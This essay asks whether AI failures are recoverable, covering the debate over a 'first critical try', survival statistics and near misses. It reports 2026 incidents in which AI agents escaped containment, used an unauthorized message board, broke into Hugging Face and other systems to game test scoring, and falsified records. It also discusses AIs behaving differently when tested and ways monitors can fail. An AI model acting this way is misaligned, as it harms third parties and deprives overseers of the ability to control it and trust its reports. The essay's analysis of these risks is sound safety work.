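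Attempts at lock-in have a poor record. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson notes that cities, companies and nations can in principle live forever, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but it still stops working properly as people keep changing it. Hanson concludes that immortality is far from enough to keep values stable. A lasting lock-in would also require a power to take over the world, which he considers unlikely. He worries more that a central authority created to prevent lock-in could end up causing it.

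Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have a partial answer. AI might let an institution restart its founders from a saved copy and ask what they thought, which no city or company could ever do, but nobody knows how well that would work. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, calls his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*. MacAskill has compared society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools, but Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls it contentious to claim that history moves from flexibility to rigidity in this way.

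### Where the disagreement lies

The two extremes leave little room for dispute, since a developer can usually withdraw a model that runs on its own computers and nobody can reverse human extinction. People can agree that weights and dangerous knowledge cannot be recalled and still disagree about whether society's defenses will be good enough. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, have more confidence in those defenses than Nielsen does.

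Rogue systems are harder to classify because people disagree about how capable they would be, and nobody knows what losses a government would accept to stop one. The dispute over gradual disempowerment is mainly about whether people would notice and resist while they still had influence. Lock-in depends on whether an AI can keep the same values for centuries while it continues to learn, and nobody has been able to test that.

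| Failure | What would repair it | What would block repair | How sure the classification is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on its developer's computers | Withdraw it and restore an earlier version | Nobody notices in time | Recoverable: very sure, though individual victims may not recover |
| Flaw copied into products or later models | Trace the copies, retrain on clean data | Unknown copies, hidden flaws, cost | Usually recoverable: fairly sure |
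| Released or stolen weights | Better defenses against misuse | Nobody can delete every copy | Release permanent: very sure. Harm recoverable: depends on the model |
| Published dangerous knowledge | Restrict materials and equipment | Cheap, common ingredients | Publication permanent: very sure. Harm recoverable: disputed |
| System outside its developer's control | Isolate it, cut networks or power, remove every copy | Speed, hidden copies, the cost of a shutdown | Recoverable if weak: fairly sure. If very capable: disputed |
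| Dependence that makes withdrawal too costly | Gradual replacement, with old skills and rival systems kept available | Lost skills, no sound substitute | Often recoverable with enough time: moderately sure |
| Gradual loss of human influence | New rules and institutions while people still have bargaining power | Competition, late detection, governments that no longer need citizens | Recoverable at first: fairly sure. Later: disputed |
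| Seizure of power by AI or by people using it | Resistance, outside intervention, divisions among the rulers | Obedient AI forces, surveillance, no outside rival | Recoverable in many past human cases. With advanced AI: disputed |
| Extinction | Nothing | Nobody is left to act | Permanent for humanity: certain |

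## Do lessons from survivable failures carry over to a failure that is not survivable?

AI will probably cause many failures that people can undo before it causes one that they can't. Developers hope to learn enough from the earlier failures to prevent the permanent one. But people may learn too little from them, or may learn things about weak systems that are false of strong ones. Wentworth writes mostly about the first problem and Yudkowsky about the second.

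### Learning too little

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* mentions two well-known ways iterative correction could fail. AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to repair it, or it might behave well to deceive people. Wentworth thinks correction can also fail for more ordinary reasons.

One reason the lessons may not carry over is that people hide problems, as in the story of the software executive whose developers stopped reporting errors. One objection is that companies routinely reward hiding problems, and humanity is still here. Wentworth replies that humanity has survived only because it was hard to kill everyone with 20th-century technology. If so, our record of surviving hidden problems is weak evidence of how we would do with more powerful technology.

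People can also miss a problem because they don't know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking a future AI to design a cheap fusion generator that anyone could build in a garage. The generator works, its owner shares the plans online, and soon the world has cheap, clean power. The generator can also easily be turned into a bomb. The AI would have said so, but nobody thought to ask, and testing the generator for its intended use would not have revealed the danger.

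Wentworth uses the example of a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder to question whether an AI could suggest the right questions. To the lord, the process looks like witchcraft. One AI adviser tells him the powder will explode, while another tells him the ceremony lets people see distant places. He doesn't know enough to judge between them, and to find out by experiment he would have to follow a recipe from an adviser he has no reason to trust. Still, he could start with a pinch of powder, because with gunpowder a small, survivable test reveals a lot about a large explosion.

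Wentworth takes his remaining example, goals that nobody can easily measure, from Christiano. People can use trial and error to find messages that get Bob to vote for Alice, but not to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because they would have no quick way to check whether they had succeeded. Police, similarly, can reduce reported crime without reducing crime, by discouraging people from reporting it. Christiano expects people to notice such problems and improve their measures for a while, until the system becomes too complex for them to follow. After that, more trial and error could make things worse, because it would keep improving the measured result instead of what people want.

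### Three failures from engineering and war

Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (May 2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence) compares the difficulty of having only one try to the weight of an airplane. Wings keep the plane up but don't make it weightless, so it will fall if they stop working. Similarly, the radio link that let engineers update the Viking 1 lander made it easier to repair, but the lander was still out of reach on Mars when a faulty update broke the link.

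A commenter objected that more careful checks on Earth could have caught the Viking mistake, so it wasn't the kind that only the real attempt could reveal. This seems right. Viking is a better example of how fragile a channel for sending corrections can be than of lessons failing to carry over.

Mars Observer is a better example of such lessons, which carried over to the mission but didn't cover everything that mattered. NASA launched the probe in September 1992, at a cost of $813 million, and lost contact with it 11 months later, three days before it was due to orbit Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapors leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had learned from earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers and knew the relevant physics extremely well, but no test on Earth reproduced 11 months of slow leakage in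 zero gravity. Yudkowsky accepts that the mission would have failed much sooner without that knowledge.

His third case is the Maginot Line, which France built to apply the lessons of the First World War. Underground railways protected its supplies, and its forts had air conditioning. French commanders expected a German army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes, which would give them time to move troops there. They discounted war games that suggested a faster crossing, and the Germans broke through. Yudkowsky points out that experience contributed to the failure by giving the generals confidence in false beliefs.

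Readers corrected some of the history, explaining that France built the Maginot Line to steer any attack into the Low Countries, where it hoped to win a single decisive battle instead of fighting another trench war. On this account, the line worked as intended, but the French army lost the battle. That makes the line less of a failure, though French commanders still misjudged how the next war would go.

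Even a correct lesson may not reach the people who need it. According to another commenter, at least two people in the Soviet Union had worked out how a reactor like Chernobyl's could explode under the conditions of the later accident. A technical fix seemed too expensive, so the manuals prohibited operators from letting the reactor approach those conditions. But to comply, operators needed a number that the control system didn't display and that a computer in a separate building had to calculate.

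### From the parts to the whole

Yudkowsky accuses his opponents of the fallacy of composition, the assumption that what is true of the parts must be true of the whole. A shoe company can make bad shoes until it makes a good one, but it may run out of money before it gets a second chance to succeed as a company. He draws the same distinction between small AI failures and AI development as a whole, as he did between France's skirmishes and the war.

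This doesn't mean that the whole is likely to fail. The company has a better chance of succeeding if it has practiced making shoes.

Yudkowsky uses "gambler's ruin" to mean a strategy of betting everything. The classical result also covers a gambler who goes broke by losing one unit at a time.

Applied to AI, the argument has several steps:

1. People can safely experiment only on AI systems that couldn't kill everyone if they tried.
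2. A system that could do so would be in a different situation, and if it reasoned well, it would know this.
3. Any method for keeping that system safe must therefore work in conditions in which nobody has been able to test it.
4. Engineers who understood their machines much better than anyone understands AI have failed when conditions changed much less.

Yudkowsky concludes that a wise engineer wouldn't try to build superintelligence with today's methods, just as they wouldn't release a contagious virus meant to stop aging.

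The second and third steps are the most convincing. As Yudkowsky says, lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether you can trust them with a billion. The temptation is different even if the person is the same.

The fourth step relies on cases that Yudkowsky chose because they failed, and he acknowledges that most space probes succeed. A former aerospace engineer gave broader figures in the comments. Until about 2009, roughly half of all cubesats, which are small satellites built from off-the-shelf parts, either never made contact or lost it within days. The failure rate later dropped to around 20 percent. The engineer thinks this was mostly because companies launched many copies of the same design and builders could buy parts that had already flown. If so, people learned things from real flights that they had not learned from ground tests, which supports Yudkowsky's argument, although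 about half of the early satellites did work.

### What Yudkowsky's critics accept

Several of Yudkowsky's best-known critics accept that there will probably be a critical try. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a response to *AGI Ruin*, Christiano agrees that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, perhaps soon and without a warning that everyone recognizes.

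However, Christiano expects people to learn a lot from experiments before then. Researchers can create and study small examples of alignment failures, and set standards for understanding AI systems that nobody can yet meet. But nothing forces them to meet those standards before they build something more powerful. Christiano therefore thinks that having only one critical try makes the problem much harder for institutions, but not so much harder for science.

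Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes war games in which institutions failed in this way. In several of them, a company's AIs, which were slightly more capable than people, warned its chief executive that they couldn't reliably align the next model without more time. The executives overruled the AIs for fear that a rival would get ahead. A role-playing exercise is weak evidence of what real executives would do, but it illustrates how a company could receive the right lesson and not act on it.

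Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, thinks of AI development as a series of rounds, in which each new level of ability brings some chance of irrecoverable catastrophe. Marks expects work with weaker AI to change that chance substantially. People can study the weaker systems, use them for safety research and make society harder to attack. How much this helps depends on how much time people have, how well they use it and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones.

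Marks expects the rounds to end either in catastrophe or in a handover to AIs that can manage from then on. The number of rounds would then be limited, which would answer the argument that small risks accumulate forever. Yudkowsky agrees that beyond some level, an AI could easily align its successor. But the handover would be a critical try, and people would have to judge correctly that the AIs were ready.

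Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* suggests that the timing of failures affects whether people can learn from them. Several AIs could disempower humanity without coordinating if each grabbed some power for itself. If one escapes from its developer in January and another in July, people may have dealt with the first before the second escapes, but they may not have time if the escapes are days apart. A war could tempt many AIs to act at once, and one AI's attempt might encourage others to join in. Failures that people could have learned from if they were spread out could therefore be catastrophic if they came together.

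Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organization Redwood Research, objects that a change in conditions doesn't always matter. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Anyone who claims that a safeguard will fail in a new situation has to identify something about the situation that would make it fail.

Shlegeris thinks the main question is whether the AI is working against people. If it is, its good behavior while it lacks power is little comfort. Shlegeris therefore wants to establish, before the AI is able to take over, that it isn't working against people, because there would then be much less reason to expect trouble once it can.

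It may be hard to test whether lessons from survivable failures carry over to one that is not survivable. Kokotajlo asks readers to imagine a space capsule whose software has a setting that is on during every test and off only when astronauts are aboard. The setting affects much of what the software does, and nobody can understand the code. A capable AI might also recognize a test and behave differently because of it, which ordinary capsules don't do.

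### Does a hostile AI also get only one try?

In a war, both sides may get only one try, and one of them often wins. Readers of *Irretrievability* pointed out that Germany's plan in 1940 was also a single attempt, and it worked. An army can make mistakes and still win if it makes fewer serious ones than its opponent, so it can have a good chance of success even with only one try.

A commenter asked whether the same problem would make an AI's first attempt at takeover likely to fail. The AI would have no experience of taking over the world and could easily misjudge how people would respond. If people caught it, they could shut it down and prepare for the next one.

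Others replied that the two sides don't face equal risks. If an AI released a pathogen that failed to spread, and nobody noticed, the AI could try something else. An attempt could also fail for the AI and still be fatal for humanity, for example if a virus killed everyone and the AI then couldn't keep its machines running. And a vastly superior AI might need only one attempt, as an adult needs only one game of chess to beat a baby. The objector answered that human society is much harder to predict than a chess game.

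The objection seems strongest for AIs only slightly more capable than people, and it gives some reason to expect failed attempts before a successful one. But people might draw the wrong lesson from those failures. The same commenter worried that a company would treat an early escape as a computer security problem and fix that without addressing the AI's motives. After several clumsy attempts, people might conclude that misaligned AI wasn't very dangerous, while later AIs learned from their predecessors' mistakes.

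### How much evidence carries over?

Yudkowsky and these critics agree that people can learn something before a critical try, but they disagree about how much. Kokotajlo says that the more an attempt differs from earlier ones, the more it counts as a first try. Sending new astronauts up in a capsule identical to ten that flew safely is hardly a first try, while launching a rocket into orbit when nothing has ever reached space is very much one.

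Scaling up in small steps doesn't necessarily help. One commenter gives the example of people who fear that a nuclear bomb will ignite the atmosphere. Setting off a bomb a tenth as powerful, and then one a fifth as powerful, won't reassure them unless they have reason to think a smaller bomb would show signs of the danger.

The same applies to alignment. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a method will fail once AI is able to take over. A method that will work passes every earlier test. A method that will fail has a probability *d* of showing trouble in those tests. If no trouble appears, the chance that the method will fail is

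(1 − *d*)/(2 − *d*)

If *d* is 90 percent, clean results lower the estimated risk from 50 percent to about 9 percent. If *d* is 50 percent, they lower it only to about 33 percent, and if *d* is 10 percent, only to about 47 percent. If an AI always recognized tests and behaved well in them, *d* would be zero and clean results would leave the estimate at 50 percent. Christiano and Marks seem to expect a higher *d* than Yudkowsky does.

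More tests help if they miss different bad methods. Ten independent tests that each catch half of the bad methods would reduce the risk to about 0.1 percent, but if all ten miss the same half, the risk stays at 33 percent.

In a debate with Shlegeris, Yudkowsky imagines that two dozen things change between AIs that people can survive testing and AIs that could kill them. People notice early signs of 12 changes and foresee another six, which they deliberately reproduce in experiments. They don't anticipate the last six. A third of their solutions fail, and everyone dies. Shlegeris doubts that so many things would change, because machine learning doesn't usually have lots of large jumps.

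Another reader objected that two-thirds might be plenty. If people rely on six independent safeguards, each with a two-thirds chance of working, there is about a 9 percent chance that all six work and about a 99.9 percent chance that at least one does. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether people need every safeguard or just one. If any of six monitors can trigger a shutdown in time, one may be enough. But if an AI must both acquire good goals and keep them as it learns, success at one can't make up for failure at the other. The safeguards may also share a weakness, which would make the 99.9 percent figure much too high.

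Kokotajlo would give humanity about a two-thirds chance of passing a single critical try if the only other problem were people's usual optimism about their own projects. He expects several such tries as each generation of AI builds the next. With just two, if they were independent, the chance of failing at least one would be 56 percent. When he also accounts for poor understanding, secrecy and competition between companies, he puts the chance of failure at 80 or 90 percent if the companies race ahead as planned. These are rough judgments, but they show that someone can be very worried without thinking any single try is hopeless.

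He also suggests improving the odds with very realistic tests, which would make a later attempt less of a first try, and layers of monitoring, which would make its failure less likely to be catastrophic. Much of his remaining hope rests on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, because it might help catch a dangerous failure before it is too late. Another commenter asked what would happen next, since a company that caught one might carry on anyway for fear of its competitors.

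Several kinds of evidence could help to settle how much carries over:

- Do safety methods developed on weaker models keep working on stronger ones? It would be especially informative if researchers could predict where a method would stop working before they tried it.
- Do models deceive people clumsily before they can do it well? Marks thinks they may, which would give developers some chances to practice.
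- Do models behave the same way when they believe nobody is testing them?
- Can researchers who examine a model's internal workings predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations?
- How often do current models still misbehave on tasks well within their abilities? One skeptic would become more hopeful if they almost never lied or deleted whole codebases. Another warned that a falling failure rate can mislead, because developers may be making the remaining failures harder to detect.

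Experiments published in June 2026 are partly encouraging about stronger models. Researchers used a lie detector to help oversee the training of Llama and Qwen language models of different sizes. The larger models showed less undetected deception, but only if the detector's own training examples covered the kind of material the models were being trained on.

A developer can meet that condition when the training material is known. Nobody can collect examples from an AI that could actually take over, though, and these models were nowhere near that capable. The experiments therefore count against the idea that oversight always gets worse as models improve, but they don't show whether oversight would still work after the change that most worries Yudkowsky.

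### Could safety measures make the first failure worse?

If people learn from small failures, preventing those failures may mean they learn less. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne go much further and argue that safety measures could do more harm than good. They imagine a climber who is bound to fall eventually and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only let her climb higher before she falls, so it would be kinder to refuse.

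The argument rests on three main assumptions about AI. The first is that a serious failure, which might be defined as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, is certain. The second is that the expected harm increases with the power of the AI that fails. The third is that safety measures delay the failure until AI is more powerful.

For example, suppose the harm from a failure doubles every year, and a safety measure delays the failure by four years. The harm is then 16 times as great. But the measure may also give people a chance of avoiding the failure altogether. If it brings the chance of failure below one in 16, or about 6 percent, it reduces expected harm, even without counting the value of the extra four years.

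The argument also requires the harm to keep growing. If human extinction is the worst possible outcome, delaying a failure that would already cause extinction can't make it worse, and people gain some extra years. Cappelen and colleagues accept that the argument would stop applying at such a limit, but they aren't sure there is one, because an AI might keep people alive and make them suffer.

Cappelen and colleagues consider the optimistic reply that safety might improve faster than the danger grows. They answer that every safeguard depends somewhere on fallible people or equipment, and that preventing all harm takes much more precision than causing some. Even if AI helped prevent harm as much as it helped cause it, the danger would sometimes get ahead by chance.

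People could also try to limit the damage, as a net does for a climber. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this would be enough in a catastrophe, but they concede that some measures both prevent falls and soften them. Handholds fixed to the rock, for instance, would make the climb easier and give a falling climber something to grab.

Another reply is to look beyond the first failure. Suppose terrorists are going to attack a village and then a town, and we can save only the village. We should save it, even though the first successful attack will then be the larger one. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but think AI is different because nobody can be sure that the later disaster will happen or that preventing the earlier one won't affect it. For example, a good safety record might attract investment and bring a worse disaster sooner.

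The argument's weakest assumption seems to be that failure is certain. If the hazard falls quickly enough, the failure may never happen, and people can use a delay to improve their methods or decide to stop. The argument works better against measures that only suppress small failures. In the discussion of *Irretrievability*, one commenter worried that an elaborate system of AIs checking one another would catch every minor problem until a cleverer AI learned to exploit the system. By then people would trust it, and the first failure they saw might be the fatal one.

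Safety measures differ in what they let people learn. A monitor that blocks a dangerous action and reports it gives people most of the lesson without the harm. Training that makes the action harder to notice may delay the failure and remove the warning.

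## What do survived failures, including the incidents of 2026, prove?

In 2026 AI agents broke into other organizations' computers several times, and each time people regained control and continued their work. Developers can fairly count these recoveries as correction. Their value as evidence about future failures depends on how people noticed and stopped the past ones, and on how much anyone can infer from a record of survival.

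### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could break into software. It had switched off many of the usual safeguards for the test, and each agent was supposed to work alone and offline. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents shared an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

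Many of these agents had unsolvable tasks, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. They had misunderstood the scoring. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them already had an answer that would have passed, so the attack gained them nothing.

OpenAI had several chances to catch this earlier. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security alert led staff to similar activity, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, after the agents crashed an internal service, responders took the service offline and rebuilt it, but their leaders didn't realize that the agents had been communicating through it. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7, and a day later the agents had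 a new message board.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its agents on July 20, about eight weeks after agents had first reached the internet without permission. OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any time, but nobody who could stop them understood what was happening. The attack died down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, and the investigators couldn't tell why the runs had ended.

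Once OpenAI understood, it acted quickly. It stopped the tests, and by July 23 it believed it had shut down every model in the family responsible. It found one more version on July 29.

Some of the agents' actions affected the tools people need to correct AI mistakes. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7 percent of the agent records they checked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents could read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. People could still investigate, but the ability to falsify records and read those secrets would have been useful to a system trying to escape correction.

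OpenAI now isolates its tests more strictly and monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing. After a very serious alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI calculates that its new monitoring would have produced an alert more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but new failures are harder to catch than ones already studied.

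### The second escape

On September 20 an OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) calls the incident the company's second such escape in three months.

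OpenAI had already paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. It then paused training and testing of its most capable models until October 1, and decided to retrain the escaped model from scratch.

The central off switch, Control Room, addresses the weakness that the September escape revealed. OpenAI has connected it to every research workload that runs models, including training, testing and data processing. The switch would have saved most of those two and a half hours, but it would have made no difference on June 27, when the staff on call decided to let the test continue.

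OpenAI also had its strongest models attack its own containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which the company published in October, reports that the models found new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. Finding such weaknesses this way is much better than finding them through a break-in, but the number that remained after two rounds of repairs is a reason for caution.

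### Failures that came to light months later

In June an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on a website for Australian Medicare statistics. OpenAI told the Australian authorities in September, so for about three months the government couldn't check the damage or fix the website because it didn't know about the incident. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. Information Age reported in November that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI has also confirmed that agents used access keys they found online to get data from the US Census Bureau.

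Anthropic took even longer to find one of its failures. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a setup error had connected them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

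The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and Anthropic learned what had happened only by searching its records later. In July it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three of the incidents. That search missed some records, so the fourth incident, from January, wasn't found until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational mistakes, but by September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. If it had stopped at its first explanation, it might have fixed the internet connection without changing the models' behavior. That would not have been enough, because Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions online after testers had connected it to the internet on purpose, in a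 case reported by the UK AI Security Institute and mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Anthropic has since added tests, monitoring and rules for the companies that run its evaluations. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. One new type of monitor would still have missed the original incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the events as not real.

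### Reading the record

Optimists have good evidence that these failures were recoverable. The Record reports that Hugging Face found unauthorized access to some internal data and several credentials, but no tampering with its public models or the software it distributes. OpenAI and Anthropic investigated the causes, published what they found and changed their procedures. At OpenAI, the time needed to notice an escape fell from weeks to minutes.

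The number of incidents may also make the trend look worse than it is. Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, before the main repairs. A company that searches its records more thoroughly will find more failures even if its models are improving.

Critics can reply that people received early warnings but didn't act on them, and that OpenAI's models escaped again after the first repairs. Companies' assurances have also been unreliable. In August, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks hadn't warned it of misalignment this severe.

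Outsiders can check only some of this. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, and their work did not cover the company's response to the incident. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman later promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot program appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

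The critics' best point is that the models keep getting stronger, so fixes made in response to one model have to work against a more capable one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, describes the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

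People inside the companies share this worry. Axios reported in November that many employees no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies reportedly had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

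A news report of employees' opinions can't show how dangerous the models are, although those employees have seen evidence that the public hasn't. Anthropic's reply is right about internal models. The model that drove the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release.

OpenAI called that attack a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators agreed, but wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one. A warning is useful only if people act on it before a failure they can't survive.

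### What a clean record allows

No AI failure has yet caused ruin. To see how reassuring that is, suppose the hazard, meaning the chance of ruin per trial, is always *h* and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without ruin is then (1 − *h*)ⁿ. Statisticians often ask how high *h* could be before such a clean record would have less than a 5 percent chance of occurring. The limit is where

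(1 − *h*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *h* the logarithm of 1 − *h* is close to −*h*. So *nh* is about 3, and the 95 percent upper bound on the hazard is about

3/*n*

After 300 clean trials, the chance of ruin per trial could still be 1 percent, in which case the next 100 trials would carry a 63 percent chance of ruin (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). It would take 30,000 clean trials to be equally confident that the total risk over the next 100 is no more than about 1 percent.

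The bound is the highest hazard that fits the record reasonably well, and the true hazard could be far lower. After 300 clean trials, someone who initially thought every hazard from 0 to 100 percent equally likely would put the chance of ruin in the next 100 trials at about 25 percent. Someone with good reason to expect a low hazard from the start would put it lower, but the record alone can't provide that reason. However long the record is, a hazard at the upper bound would mean a 95 percent chance of ruin if people repeated the same number of trials.

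It is also hard to say what counts as a trial. If Anthropic's 141,006 test runs were independent, they would give an upper bound of about one in 47,000 on the chance of ruin per run. But one shared mistake could affect thousands of runs, so they may amount to far fewer independent trials. Similarly, the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board influenced one another, so they shouldn't be counted as 1,200 separate pieces of evidence that such agents don't cause ruin.

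The bound fails altogether if later systems differ in ways that affect the hazard, for example by being able to take over the world when earlier systems couldn't.

### Only survivors can examine the record

There is a further problem with records of survival. If an AI had caused human extinction, nobody would be around to record it, so everyone who looks at the record sees one without extinction, whatever the hazard was. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argue that this makes people underestimate the risk of catastrophe. ("Anthropic" here refers to the effect of observers' own existence on what they can observe, and has nothing to do with the company.)

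Imagine 100 planets like Earth, each with a 50 percent chance of an enormous volcanic eruption that kills everyone nine times out of ten. On average, 50 planets have no eruption, 45 have one that kills everyone, and five have one that leaves survivors. Of the 55 planets still inhabited, only five, or about 9 percent, have had an eruption. Inhabitants who took that as the chance of an eruption would be far too optimistic.

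In general, if a catastrophe has probability *P* and kills all observers with probability *Q*, the survivors' figure is too low by a factor of

(1 − *PQ*)/(1 − *Q*)

In the example, the factor is 0.55/0.1, or 5.5. It grows without limit as *Q* approaches 1, so the record is least informative about the worst catastrophes.

The main criticism of the anthropic shadow is that survival is itself evidence. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the shadow doesn't bias estimates of risk in the way its proponents claim. If the probability of an eruption on a planet is *P*, the chance of no eruption is 1 − *P*, whether eruptions are deadly or harmless. A past without eruptions therefore favors a low *P* equally in both cases, provided people count their own survival as evidence. Survivors misjudge the risk only if they first take their survival for granted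 and then estimate the frequency of disasters from the record.

A thought experiment by the philosopher John Leslie supports this reply. A prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen, and they all miss. The prisoner could not have lived to observe the alternative, but it would still be absurd not to suspect that they missed on purpose.

The dispute makes little difference for AI so far, because three years of survival is too short a record to change anyone's estimate much under either view. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the yearly hazard has been 5 percent or 0.1 percent. After those three years, Thomas's approach lowers the probability of the higher hazard from 50 percent to about 46 percent. Someone who thinks survival is no evidence about the hazard would leave it at 50 percent.

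### What near misses add

Engineers who deal with rare disasters study near misses, which are much more common and leave people alive to report them.

Aviation learned the value of sharing such reports from a crash in December 1974. A TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which crews can report such mistakes to the whole industry. OpenAI's observations in May likewise didn't reach the people who could have used them, even though those people also worked at OpenAI.

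Nuclear engineers also use near misses to calculate risk. After an incident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor program estimates the chance that the remaining protections would have failed too. Suppose a reactor loses its main cooling once every ten years, the backup fails one time in 100, and operators then fail to improvise a solution one time in ten. The core would be damaged about once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate this without seeing a meltdown, because they can count cooling failures and test the backup repeatedly.

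The calculation should use the probability that each step goes wrong given that the earlier ones already have. At Fukushima in 2011, the earthquake cut off outside power and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the backup generators. Multiplying the separate probabilities of losing outside power and losing the generators would have made the disaster look far less likely than it was.

People can also mistake a near miss for proof of safety. Before the *Challenger* disaster in 1986, hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on several flights. In one case the gas had eaten through about a third of a seal's radius, and NASA officials described this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the disaster, objected that the seals weren't supposed to erode at all. The damage showed that something was happening that the engineers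 didn't understand.

The limited harm from the attack on Hugging Face also doesn't prove that the remaining protections worked. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nobody knows what would have happened if they had been trying to avoid being shut down. Suppose there are four such incidents a year. If one in 1,000 would lead to ruin, the yearly risk is about 0.4 percent, but if the figure is one in a million, the risk is a thousand times lower. People can count the incidents, but they have no good way yet to tell which figure is right. OpenAI says that safety arguments for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

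Researchers can rerun an AI near miss from the middle, which they can't do with airplanes or reactors. One of Anthropic's research models broke into other organizations' accounts but stopped as soon as it recognized that they were real. When Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the same run, it usually carried on with the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck rather than a working safeguard. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to ask similar questions after serious incidents, including whether an agent would have done something worse in different circumstances. The answers could help researchers estimate how close a near miss came to disaster, at least for models that don't behave differently when they recognize a test.

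## Can an agent learn by trial and error when some errors are permanent?

Learning theory is the mathematical study of how systems improve with experience. Nearly all of its proofs that trial and error works assume that no single mistake is too harmful, as Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. The theorems are about an agent, such as a robot or a program, that acts in an environment it doesn't fully know. A civilization developing AI isn't an agent of this kind, so the theorems apply to it only by analogy. They are still useful because they state exactly what a learner needs to avoid ruin while it learns.

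### Regret and recoverable mistakes

Theorists usually judge a learner by its regret, which is how much less reward it collects than a reference policy would have. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the reference is often the best policy possible. The usual goal is for regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds. For example, a learner whose regret after *T* rounds is √*T* is 100 points behind the reference after 10,000 rounds, an average of 0.01 points per round. After a million rounds it is 1,000 points behind, but the average has fallen to 0.001 points per round.

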